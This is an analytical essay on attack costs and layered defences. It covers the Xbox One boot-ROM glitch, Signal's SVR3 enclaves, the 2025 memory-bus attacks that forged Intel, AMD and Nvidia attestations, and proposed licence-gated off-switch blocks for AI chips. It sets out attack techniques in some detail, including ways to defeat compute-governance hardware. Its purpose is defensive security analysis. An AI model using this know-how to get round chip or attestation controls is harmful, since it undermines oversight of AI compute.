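Most of the work was finding out when to trigger the glitch. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed summary of the talk, reports that Gaasedelen started in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. Microsoft had turned off the status codes and test ports, and 37 random pauses took up about half of the boot ROM's running time. He measured the chip's power use, monitored its traffic with other components and built a circuit to amplify the faint signals it gave off while reading its fuses. Those signals came at a steady interval before the step he wanted to disturb, so the random pauses did not spoil his timing. He used a preliminary glitch to turn the status codes back on, and he used AI to write emulators of the boot ROM so that he could test attacks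 on them.

Each glitch worked on about 1% of attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both worked together about once in 10,000 attempts. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken* mentions an estimate of one in a million, which is what two independent one-in-1,000 events would give. That estimate is hard to reconcile with The CyberSec Guru's report that the attack succeeds within one to thirty minutes. For the attack to succeed within half an hour on average, the console would have to restart more than 500 times a second at odds of one in a million, but only about six times a second at one in 10,000.

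Only the original 2013 model is known to be vulnerable. The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had switched on circuits to detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, and that later models split the security work between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects a glitch could defeat the detectors too, but he has not shown this and has no plans to try.

### How many tries the search needed

The success rate at the right settings is a poor guide to how long it takes to find them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each of the two glitches has 1,000 possible settings, but the right one works only 1% of the time. An attacker who can recognise each success separately can try every setting 100 times, which takes 100,000 restarts per glitch and 200,000 in total. If the attacker sees a result only when both glitches succeed, there are a million combinations to try 10,000 times each, or 10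 billion restarts.

Gaasedelen's search was somewhere in between. He first made the second glitch work with the memory limits still on, which showed that he could divert the processor, but only within one area. Turning the limits off shifted the timing of the second glitch, so he had to search for the right timing again. He already knew the setting for the first glitch, but it worked on only one boot in a hundred. In the invented example, each test of the second glitch would therefore take 100 restarts, and the second search would take 10 million.

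| What the attacker can recognise | Restarts needed | Time at ten restarts a second |
|---|---|---|
| Each glitch separately | 200,000 | about 6 hours |
| The first separately, the second only after the first has worked | 10.1 million | about 12 days |
| Only both together | 10 billion | about 32 years |

The middle row fits the millions of restarts reported in both accounts. Because the attack needed two glitches in one boot, the second search took about 100 times as many tries, but the total was not the product of the tries in each search.

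It also did not multiply the attacker's spending by anything like 100, because a failed try only restarted the console and cost almost nothing. The most expensive side effect The CyberSec Guru mentions is that the search wore out several flash memory chips, which Gaasedelen replaced with a sturdier type.

If the chip had permanently disabled itself after ten failed starts, 10 million tries would have used up a million consoles, worth about $500m at the launch price of $499. Even with both settings known, each success would have used up about 1,000 consoles. Microsoft could hardly have sold such a console, because some owners would have disabled working machines by unplugging them during startup. A chip in a data centre has a steadier power supply, so its designer could set a stricter limit. The chip would have to count each start before the first vulnerable step, and the counter would need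 its own protection against glitches.

### Many protections, one foundation

Someone counting the Xbox One's protections would have reached a large number, but most of them did not add to the cost of Bliss:

| Protection | What it had to prevent | How Bliss got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled status codes | Following the boot from outside | A preliminary glitch turned them back on |
| Random pauses | Hitting a chosen moment | Signals shortly before the target gave a fresh time reference |
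| Memory limits in the boot ROM | Spreading from one hijacked part to the rest | The first glitch stopped the chip from turning them on |
| Two kinds of signature on later code | Running unauthorised code | Gaasedelen's code took over before the chip checked either |
| Hypervisor and virtual machines | Spreading from an app or game to the rest of the console | They load after the boot ROM, so he could alter them |

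The two signatures protect against a flaw in either method, as in hybrid key exchange. But the same processor checked both, so an attacker who controlled it could skip both checks.

Gaasedelen had to deal with each of the first three protections, but he used glitching against two of them and again to divert the processor. After he had built the equipment and learned the technique for the preliminary glitch, each further glitch took him less work than it would have taken a beginner. ENISA's scoring accounts for this kind of shared weakness. Detectors with their own power supply, or a second processor that repeats the work slightly later, would have resisted voltage glitches for a different reason and so required new skills.

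The hypervisor and the virtual machines did not add to the cost of an attack that began at the boot ROM. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," Gaasedelen said, according to the news site Pure Xbox. Every later layer relied on the boot ROM to load it unaltered. Suppose the boot ROM costs $1m to break and each of four layers above it costs $5m. An attacker who starts with an app and works down pays up to $21m for complete control and may lose it at the next update, while one who starts at the boot ROM pays $1m and keeps control after updates.

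Bond and Clayton misused the top layer of IBM's 4758 coprocessor without getting into the layers beneath it, whereas Bliss broke the bottom layer of the Xbox One and exposed everything above it. In both cases the attackers needed to defeat only the layer that controlled what they wanted. Dependent layers add to an attacker's work only if the attacker has to pass through them in order, which is why Collateral Damage stopped at one virtual machine.

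Remote attestation also depends on the boot ROM. According to mike_hearn, an attacker who controls it can run altered software that is hard to detect remotely, but Microsoft's servers can still identify the console as a 2013 model. Someone relying on reports from AI chips could similarly stop trusting every chip of an affected model. That would be cheap if few such chips were in use, but very expensive if they made up most of a country's supply.

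### Twelve years as evidence

Before Bliss, Xbox engineers called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to TechSpot, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that its architecture appeared to have succeeded. They also wrote that random delays and the removal of timing signals make stable glitch attacks nearly impossible. The Xbox One had both protections.

As with the 4758's enclosure, the console's record is weak evidence of its security if few people seriously tried to break it. If a capable two-year project has an even chance of success, the console would remain unbroken half the time after one such project, but less than 2% of the time after six in a row. Twelve years is long enough for one such project or six, and nobody has published a count of the failed ones.

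There are reasons to think the number was small. Most of the console's games also run on ordinary PCs, where they are easier to copy. Microsoft also offered an official developer mode that lets owners run their own software, so people who only wanted to use emulators or write small programs did not need to hack the console. De Meo notes that Collateral Damage gave control of the same environment as developer mode. Gaasedelen had no interest in piracy and presented his work as useful for repairing and preserving old consoles.

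The rival PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month and sold twice as many units, and hackers had jailbroken it by 2016, according to Kotaku. If hackers' efforts were proportional to sales, the Xbox One would have lasted about twice as long, but it lasted at least four times as long. Better design may explain some of the difference, although with only two consoles to compare, it could easily be luck.

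The dates also depend on what counts as a break. Chen claimed in 2019 that nobody had cracked either console to enable piracy. A jailbreak lets an owner run unapproved software, which may or may not include pirated games, so he and Kotaku may have been using different standards. If running any unapproved software counts, Collateral Damage arguably broke the Xbox One in 2024.

People who followed the hacking scene dispute that nobody cared, recalling that the hackers who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and couldn't. The difficulty of the attack supports their view better than how long the console lasted. Attackers broke the 360 with one glitch, guided by status codes and aided by a processor they could slow down, while the Xbox One required a chain of glitches against a chip that gave almost no feedback. Microsoft's design clearly made the console harder to break, but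 lack of interest probably accounts for a good part of the twelve years.

The developer mode is an imperfect precedent for AI chips. A governed chip that did not restrict ordinary work would also give most owners no reason to attack it. But anyone who wanted to do what the chip forbids would have just as strong a motive as before, and might gain far more from success than a games pirate.

### Time to break and cost to break

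The time to break a device runs from its release to the first successful attack, including any years when nobody tried. The cost to break it includes only the work and equipment. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, but the project that broke it took about two.

Neither Gaasedelen nor the accounts of his talk give a budget. If he had worked full-time for two years at $250,000 a year and spent $100,000 on equipment, the total would have been $600,000. This leaves out help from others. mike_hearn writes that somebody had to read the boot ROM's code from the silicon under an electron microscope, and leaked diagrams of the circuit board had been available for years. The total also leaves out failed projects. If one such project in ten succeeded, an attacker should expect to spend about $6m per success. Even that is 0.6% of the budget of the billion-dollar project that *Embedded Off-Switches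 for AI Compute* takes as its main threat, and such a project could hire several teams and finish sooner.

Microsoft's $600 target applied to each user, so it was closer to an exploitation cost than an identification cost. If more than 1,000 people share the result of identification work that costs $600,000, the cost per person is less than $600. The target has the same weakness against an electron microscope. A user would not buy one to save the price of ten games, but one person with access to a laboratory could read the code once and share it with everybody.

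The exploitation cost of Bliss is still uncertain. According to The CyberSec Guru, the finished attack needs only a cheap microcontroller, a few wires and some soldering. But *Achieving Bliss Part 1* describes Torus's attempt to repeat it with inexpensive parts after the recording of the talk appeared in March 2026. Torus worked on it more or less continuously and reproduced only the preliminary glitch, which turns the status codes back on. One badly labelled component delayed the work by a week or two. A conference talk is less complete than the script ENISA has in mind, so the next attacker has to repeat some of the discovery.

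Breaking consoles may also be getting easier. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, reports that AI tools now help even unskilled hackers defeat console protections. Z0RN (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2*, reports that a security researcher demonstrated a software jailbreak of that console in October, about sixteen months after its release. A commenter replying to mike_hearn had pointed out that the Switch 2 runs security processors in pairs, so that a glitch in one shows up as a mismatch with the other. That protection was aimed at attacks like Bliss, but a software attack doesn't need to glitch the processor.

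## Signal's three-vendor key recovery and the memory-bus attacks of 2025

Most of the Xbox One's protections relied on its boot ROM, so breaking that one layer exposed everything above it. Signal, an encrypted messaging service with tens of millions of users, designed Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) with three layers that do not rely on one another. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe how SVR3 splits a user's recovery secret among enclaves from three vendors. They say the layers could multiply an attacker's difficulty because no single break should stay useful for long. In autumn 2025, two research teams published cheap attacks on two of the three kinds of enclave, and one of the flaws they exploited can't be repaired by the vendor on existing chips.

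### Splitting a secret among three clouds

Signal's servers can't read its users' data, so a user who loses a phone also loses their settings, contacts and group memberships unless there is a backup. Signal lets users protect this backup with a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the system has to count wrong guesses and block further attempts after too many. Signal's staff could reset a counter on an ordinary server, so Signal keeps the counter in an enclave.

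Apple, Google and WhatsApp also protect backups with secure hardware, but each relies on a single type, so one break could expose many users. SVR3 uses Intel's SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud, and Amazon's own Nitro enclaves. The secret stays safe if any two of the three fail, even if an attacker also controls the clouds that run them.

Running an ordinary PIN check in each enclave would have made the system weaker than a single enclave. An attacker who broke any one of them could have worked out the PIN and then used it on the other two. SVR3 instead uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets a server process a PIN without seeing it. A toy version works as follows, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 23:

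1. The phone turns the PIN into a number, say 3, and picks a random power, say 4. It sends the enclave 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.
2. The enclave holds a secret power for this user, say 5. It calculates 12^5, which leaves 18, and sends that back.
3. The phone undoes its own random power, which in this case means cubing 18. The result leaves 13, the same as 3^5.

The enclave receives only the number 12, which could have come from any PIN. The phone ends up with the number 13, which nobody can calculate without both the PIN and the enclave's secret power. The real numbers are so large that nobody can work backwards to the secret power. The phone does this with all three enclaves and needs all three results to rebuild the secret.

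An attacker who has broken two enclaves can calculate their results for all 10,000 PINs, but can't tell which PIN is right without the third. SVR3 therefore prevents the separate testing that defeated the router PINs. The attacker can still test the enclaves separately, because someone who breaks SGX can see that the break worked before moving on to the next vendor.

The enclaves can't tell a right guess from a wrong one either, so each deletes its secret power after a fixed number of requests, u, unless the user's phone renews it. For n enclave types, of which an attacker may compromise up to t, Connell and colleagues give the maximum number of PIN guesses as:

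⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

With n = 3 and t = 2, this is u. Signal describes the limit as very small. If u were 10, an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. An attacker who had broken all three enclaves could ignore the limit and try every PIN at once.

### Seven copies of each counter

An attacker with physical access to a server could also restore an old copy of its memory, including the old guess count, and gain more guesses. In the production design, each cloud therefore runs seven servers in different places, and at least five must agree on every change. Any two groups of five share at least three servers, so if the attacker has rolled back only two, at least one of the shared servers still has the true count and blocks the change.

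For a system of m servers to withstand the rollback of s of them, ⌊(m + s)/2⌋ + 1 must agree. Connell and colleagues chose s = 2, so an attacker has to tamper with three servers. The servers are alike, so the same method works on all three, and the extra work is getting into two more data centres.

The copies give no such protection against an attacker who can read memory instead of rolling it back. Every server holds every user's data, so reading any one of the seven is enough. In an attack tree, the servers are therefore alternatives for an attacker who wants to read data, although tampering requires compromising them jointly.

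### What the three vendors cost, and what became of SVR3

The servers are cheap. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user per year. Connell and colleagues estimate that a full system for 500 million users would cost $37,663 a month, or about $0.0009 per user per year. About $23,500 of that monthly cost is for the servers at Google and Amazon. These figures exclude the engineering work of supporting three kinds of enclave, which differ in how they attest to their code and in which attacks they resist. Storing or recovering a key takes about a third of a second.

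Signal added support for the production enclaves to its client software in 2024, according to its *Releases*. Connell and colleagues reported that July that part of SVR3 had reached millions of users and that the full system would follow. Signal then withdrew SVR3. In January 2025 a developer removed a disused field for SVR3 credentials from Signal's server code. Beeper's *Releases*, which reproduces Signal's release notes, includes the line "Completely remove SVR3 support" in an update from March 2025.

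The notes give no reason. Beeper also records that Signal was still updating the enclaves of SVR2, the previous version, in early 2026. SVR2 uses the same system of replicated servers but relies on Intel SGX alone. By 2026, then, Signal had built and partly deployed SVR3 but was no longer using it to protect its users.

### Why renewal can multiply the difficulty

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in all three enclave types in the same period. Vendors fix most flaws soon after learning of them, and users change their secrets from time to time. Data stolen from Intel's enclave in January would therefore be no use to an attacker who broke AMD's in December.

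Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker spends $1m looking for flaws in each of three enclave types every 90 days, which is about how long Signal needs to get a new version of its app to all its users. Each search has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, the searches are independent, and a break lasts until the end of the 90-day period. The chance of having all three breaks in the same period is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

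| What the attacker needs | Average wait | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave type | 10 periods (about 2.5 years) | $10m |
| Three types, keeping every break | 18 periods (about 4.4 years) | $30m |
| Three types in the same period | 1,000 periods (about 250 years) | $3bn |

If every break keeps working, the costs of the three layers add up to $30m. If breaks expire, the attacker has to search for all three in every period, and the cost is a hundred times higher. Repairs and new secrets have the same effect as restarts had on the Xbox One.

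Renewal has to cover the user's secret as well as the flawed enclaves, because an attacker who copied the Intel enclave's data before a repair still has it afterwards. The conference version of Connell and colleagues' paper left this gap by defining simultaneous breaks as those within the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. A longer version closes the gap by using the time between renewals of the user's secret instead.

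| | Users renew their secrets | Users keep the same secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors repair flaws | The attacker needs three flaws and three thefts in one period | The attacker can steal data from one enclave and keep it until the next flaw turns up |
| Flaws stay open | The attacker can collect flaws for years and then use all three in one period | The attacker can collect both flaws and stolen data for years |

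Only the top left cell supports the claim that the cost of discovery multiplies. In the bottom left cell, the attacker still has to carry out all three thefts in one period, which is inconvenient, but can spend as long as necessary on the research.

SVR3 probably would not have stayed in the top left cell. Its users renewed their secrets by re-entering their PINs, so someone who stopped using the app would have kept the same secret indefinitely. Signal has since made renewal more automatic in its message backups. In *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups*, Connell (2026) describes how each new backup overwrites a stored token that the previous backup needed, so someone who later obtains the user's permanent key can't open old backups with it.

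Repairs are harder to guarantee because a vendor can't fix a flaw that an attacker keeps secret. The leak in Infineon's signature code went unnoticed for about 14 years. Suppose a flaw in the invented example stays open for ten periods on average, and finding a new one takes the attacker another ten. The attacker can then break each enclave type about half the time and all three at once about an eighth of the time, compared with one period in 1,000 before.

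Some flaws outlast a repair even when the vendor knows about them. AMD's chips sign their attestations with a key that changes with the firmware version, so that an updated chip can prove it is up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, reports a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind these keys from AMD's Milan processors, one of the two families that SVR3 used at Google. An attacker with the seed should be able to calculate the key for a newer version as well, so an attestation signed with that key may not prove that the chip has been updated.

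Flaws in a governed AI chip would be harder to fix than flaws in Signal's servers, because the manufacturer can't alter a boot ROM or other fixed circuits after production, and the owner may refuse to install updates. Breaks would then accumulate, and the cost of discovery would fall back to the sum in the middle row of the first table. Licences that expire every month would not change this, because a new licence doesn't repair the flaw that let the owner get round the old one. They could raise the exploitation cost if the owner had to repeat some physical work on every chip each month.

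### Three attacks on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and reads and writes it over a set of wires called the memory bus. Server enclaves encrypt this data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the wires should see only gibberish. An attacker can tap them with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

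This once required expensive equipment, estimated at around $170,000. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could learn from the bus which memory addresses an enclave was using, though not the data stored there. Raluca Ada Popa worked on both that attack and SVR3, and SVR3's designers took care that the pattern of addresses would reveal nothing about a user's secret. They also accounted for interposers that put back old data.

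The attacks of 2025 went further for much less money. An American team published WireTap and a European team published Battering RAM within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. The American team then extended its work to newer memory with the TEE.fail attack, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in *TEE.fail*.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
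|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the current standard for servers |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Reads the encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses to interfere with encrypted data | Reads the encrypted traffic |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker obtained | The key that signs Intel attestations | Protected data and the ability to defeat attestation | An Intel key for forging attestations, and a signing key from inside an AMD enclave |

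All three attacks require physical access to the server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team built its interposer from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key takes under 45 minutes. TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). These requirements would hinder a burglar in a data centre but not the server's owner.

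The low prices cover only equipment, as with the $995 board that searched for the IBM 4758's keys. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across at least eight memory modules, because their equipment could watch only one channel. They also had to slow the enclave down and synchronise it with their measurements. They don't report what this research cost. Anyone who repeats the attack needs tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals.

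### Encryption that repeats itself

The attacks succeeded because of how servers encrypt memory. Intel's method always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same block, so an attacker who can't decrypt a block can still recognise it when it reappears.

Keysight (2025) explains how the WireTap team used this. They had the enclave store values they knew and recorded how each one looked on the bus, building a dictionary of encrypted blocks. A dictionary with 16 entries would be enough to read a block that could hold only 16 possible values. No dictionary could cover every possible random 128-bit key, but programs often break a key into small pieces when they use it.

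Each ECDSA signature uses a secret nonce. To save time, the signing code prepares a short table of results and looks up one entry for every few bits of the nonce. The TEE.fail attackers recognised each entry as it crossed the bus, worked out the nonce piece by piece and calculated the private key. One signature was enough to recover Intel's attestation key. The code they attacked on AMD's processor always took the same time, which prevents timing leaks like those in TPM-FAIL but did not stop them from watching the data on the bus.

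The encryption also lacks protection against replay. The processor doesn't check whether a block is the latest version, so an attacker can record one and put it back later. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had this check, and encrypting the same data twice gave different results. But the checks need extra memory and time for every block, and those enclaves could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave up the stronger guarantees to protect up to a terabyte.

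AMD made a similar compromise, since both companies wanted fast encryption for very large memories and neither tried to stop an attacker with a probe. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from other software on the server, which stopped earlier attacks. An interposer bypasses this protection by reading the data outside the processor.

Designers of AI chips face the same choice. These chips move so much data to and from memory that checking every block would add a lot of overhead. Some have their memory inside their own package, where a simple interposer doesn't fit, but an attacker who could reach the memory connections could still exploit the weakness.

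### A genuine GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking anything Nvidia made. Customers who want to run an AI model privately on a cloud GPU rely on two signed reports. One comes from the server's main processor and shows that it is running the expected program in a genuine enclave. The other comes from the GPU and shows that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with its protections turned on. The program in the enclave collects the GPU's report and passes it to the customer.

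Chuang and colleagues used the Intel key they had extracted to sign a report describing an enclave that didn't exist, and the customer's software accepted it because the signature was valid. They then took a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Nothing in the report tied it to the machine that delivered it. The customer relied on the program in the enclave to make that connection correctly, but the attackers could now run any program they liked.

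They demonstrated this on two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for talking to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation even though their workloads ran without any enclave protection.

An attacker who can forge Intel's attestation report does not need to forge Nvidia's, because a borrowed GPU can supply a genuine one, though a customer who received both reports might have expected an attack to require two breaks. Suppose forging Intel's report costs $1,000 in equipment and forging Nvidia's would cost $50m. Breaking two independent layers would cost just over $50m, but the attacker pays $1,000 plus the price of borrowing the GPU for a while.

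This is a serious problem for schemes that would use today's hardware to check how companies use AI chips. The GPU's report identifies the chip and its settings, but the customer relies on the enclave on the main processor to identify the program that controls the GPU. An owner who can forge the processor's report could claim to be running an approved program while running a different one.

A better design would give the GPU its own encrypted connection to whoever is checking it. The owner could still relay messages from a genuine GPU elsewhere but couldn't read or alter them, and only the GPU that signed the report could use private data sent over that connection. A check on how chips are used would also need the GPU itself to report what it was running. Otherwise an owner could use one GPU running only permitted work to respond to every check while the others ran the forbidden work.

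A shared master key also made the damage worse at Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57m. All its participating servers held the same key and relied on SGX to protect it. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. An attacker could do this by breaking any one of the network's many enclaves.

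### What the attacks would have done to SVR3

Two of SVR3's three enclave types shared a weakness. Its Intel servers at Microsoft belonged to the generation that WireTap and Battering RAM affect, and Battering RAM also works on AMD's enclaves. If each enclave type had a 0.2 chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance of all three being broken would be 0.008. If Intel's and AMD's were always broken together, it would be 0.04, the same as with two independent layers.

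The shared technique saves an attacker much more work in discovering the attacks than in carrying them out. An outsider would still have to get an interposer into a server at Microsoft and another at Google, and would also need a way into Amazon's. The three companies have separate guards and staff, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the physical protections at large clouds as extremely robust. It adds that nobody knows whether a government could compel a cloud to attack its own enclaves. If the United States government could, the separation would protect less than it seems to, since all three companies are American.

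Amazon's enclave is the hardest to judge because Amazon has not published how Nitro encrypts memory and does not claim that it resists physical attack. Connell and colleagues mention memory encryption only for Nitro enclaves on Amazon's Graviton chips. In June 2024, SVR3's Nitro enclaves were running on Intel-based servers, though Signal was considering a move to Graviton. An attacker probing the memory bus might therefore have found this layer easier to read than the other two.

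Amazon has a considerable advantage in that it largely keeps its Nitro machines in its own data centres, whereas anyone can buy an Intel server, put an interposer in it at home and extract a key that signs valid attestations. SVR3's servers use attestation to check that a new server runs the right code before they admit it to their group and send it a copy of all the data. The check is meant to stop a dishonest Signal administrator from adding a rogue server. With a forged Intel attestation, the administrator could probably have passed it without entering Microsoft's building, unless Signal also checked which machine had signed the attestation.

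The attack on AMD's Milan processors might have allowed the same thing at Google. In that case, an insider with two purchased servers could have defeated two of the three layers without help from any cloud provider, and the seven copies in each cloud would have made no difference. Only the Nitro layer would have held, because Amazon controls both the hardware and the building.

So SVR3 would probably have survived these attacks, though with a smaller margin than its three layers suggest. But Signal had already gone back to relying on Intel alone by the time the attacks appeared. The limit on PIN guesses now depends on Intel's enclaves, the guards at the data centre and the honesty of the people who can add servers.

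### Certifying where a machine is

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, so neither company regards the attacks as a failure of its product. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The flaw will last as long as the chips do, so breaks can accumulate.

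The companies' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud, because the bank can rely on the cloud to guard the building. It is much less reasonable for blockchain services that let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, said in an interview that Wombatech reproduces, "We don't know where the hardware is." The problem would be harder for a governed AI chip, because its checker would know where the hardware was and that the likely attacker owned the building.

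Some enclave users have responded by asking for proof of where an enclave runs as well as what code it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that several blockchain projects were introducing. One checks that a server is in a known cloud. The stricter one accepts only individually listed processors that somebody has confirmed to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) applies the first approach to virtual machines by tying the enclave's attestation to evidence about the data centre it runs in.

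A list of approved processors would have blocked the cheapest attack on attestation. A key taken from a second-hand server is valid, but the server's processor is not on the list, so the attacker has to get into a guarded building or persuade someone to certify the wrong machine. The list therefore makes physical access a separate layer again, but it doesn't repair the encryption, and its strength depends entirely on whoever signs it.

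The endorsement also has to cover where the machine has been. An attacker who has a server for an afternoon can extract its key, remove the interposer and put the server back. The key remains valid, and a later inspection might find nothing wrong. The certifier would therefore have to vouch for the processor's custody from the time its keys were installed, including the journey from the factory, or have the manufacturer issue new keys once the machine was in a secure place. A cloud operator guarding its customers' data can plausibly sign such a statement itself, but the owner of a governed AI chip could not. That statement would have to come from someone whose guards, seals or cameras the owner doesn't control.

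## Embedded off-switches: thousands of security blocks on one AI chip

Signal's system had three layers, each in a different company's data centres. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, James Petrie proposes putting thousands of layers on every AI chip. Petrie had earlier suggested a firmware off-switch, which would be quicker to introduce because it uses security hardware that chips already have, but a skilled physical attacker might need to defeat only one part of it. The new design spreads small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block stops a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic from working unless the block has recently received a signed licence.

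### The licence cycle

A block keeps a count of how much more work it will allow, called its usage allowance. The cycle runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, the allowance is zero and the logic that the block controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, in this case a random 128-bit number that it uses only once. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to a licensing authority.
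3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The result is a licence for that block.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its permanent circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until a new licence arrives.

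The authority never has to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by shielding the chip and keeping it offline. The nonces stop the owner from reusing old licences. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and renewed twice a day, the authority would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce matched an old one would still be about one in 10^25.

The essential logic can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates and generating random numbers takes fewer than 100, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

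Petrie wants to stop both attackers described earlier, the secret billion-dollar project and the state working openly, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. The state may also own advanced laboratory tools and know of secret weaknesses in cryptography. To unlock 10,000 chips, the secret project could spend an average of at most $100,000 per chip, including research.

### Copies and designs

An attacker facing 10,000 identical security blocks has to study only one design. Suppose the signature check mistakenly accepts a signature of all zeros. Anyone who discovers this can send the same fake licence to every block on every chip. The extra blocks add nothing to the effort of finding the flaw and almost nothing to the effort of exploiting it.

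Copies help much more against physical attacks. A focused ion beam is a laboratory tool that can cut and rewire circuits, and an attacker could use one to make a block act as if it always had a licence. The attacker only has to work out once which connection to change, but then has to make that change 10,000 times on each chip.

The copies may even make that research cheaper, because each chip contains 10,000 blocks to practise on. At $30,000 per chip, as in the earlier examples, each practice block costs $3. The attacker can probably also tell when a change has worked, because that part of the chip starts running without a licence.

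Petrie proposes that engineers vary the security blocks, either by producing several physical layouts of the same design or by building blocks that work in different ways.

| What the blocks have in common | Finding a logical flaw | Working out a physical alteration | Altering one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and layout | Once | Once | 10,000 alterations |
| Same design, different layouts | Once | Once per layout | 10,000 alterations |
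| Different designs | Once per design, unless they share the flaw | Once per design | 10,000 alterations |

If each design costs $20m to break, 10,000 copies of one design cost $20m and 2,500 copies of each of four designs cost $80m, assuming the designs share no weaknesses and the chip can't work without all four. At that rate, it would take 50 designs to use up a billion-dollar budget. The identification costs of different designs add up, while more copies multiply the physical work on each chip.

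### When every alteration has to succeed

Copies also reduce the chance that a physical attack on a whole chip will succeed. If each alteration works with probability s, independently of the others, all n work with probability s^n. The result for 10,000 blocks depends heavily on s, and on whether the attacker can leave some blocks alone:

| Blocks the attacker must defeat | 99% success per block | 99.9% | 99.99% |
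|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2 in 10^44 | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |
| At least 9,900 | 53% | almost certain | almost certain |

If each alteration succeeds 99% of the time, an attacker will practically never unlock a chip that needs all 10,000, but at 99.99%, more than one chip in three will be unlocked. Chipmakers already achieve far higher reliability across billions of transistors, but an attacker has to alter finished chips, which is much harder.

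The number of blocks that the attacker must defeat matters just as much. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker would have to get around every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable a majority. If a majority were enough, an attacker with a 60% chance of defeating each block would almost certainly succeed. Manufacturers often sell processors with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker might similarly do without the parts of the chip whose blocks they failed to defeat. Designers could make this harder by placing blocks where the chip has no spare parts, such as in the connections between cores.

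But a chip that needs every block to work can also fail for legitimate users. If each block wrongly rejects a valid licence once in a million times, about 1% of chips will stop at each renewal, or 100 in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control the problem. Letting the chip run with a few failed blocks would also solve it, but would move the attacker from the first row of the table towards the second.

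The calculation also assumes that a failed alteration ruins the chip. If the attacker could try again, a 99% success rate would mean about 10,100 alterations per chip on average, and the work would add up instead of multiplying. Petrie therefore wants the security transistors right next to the essential logic, where a mistake is likely to destroy something the chip needs.

Glitches raise the same problem, because a disturbance to a shared power supply can reach many blocks at once. Petrie suggests that the blocks run their checks at random times. Suppose each check happens at one of 1,000 possible moments and a well-timed pulse makes the block accept a fake licence. One pulse would defeat about ten of the 10,000 blocks. If those blocks kept their allowance while the attacker worked on the rest, about 9,800 pulses would defeat them all, which takes 16 minutes at ten pulses a second. Random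 timing would therefore do little on its own. Petrie also proposes glitch detectors that reset the allowance, so each detected pulse would erase the attacker's progress.

Even small departures from independence can invalidate the calculation. Suppose an attacker's alterations all work on 99 chips out of 100 and all fail on the last one, perhaps because someone set up the machine badly. The average success rate per block is still 99%, but the attacker unlocks 99% of the chips instead of 2 in 10^44. In Lohn's formula for layers that fail together, a dependence factor of about 1.01 cancels the entire benefit of the other 9,999 blocks. If all the blocks share a logical flaw, the attacker doesn't have to alter any of them.

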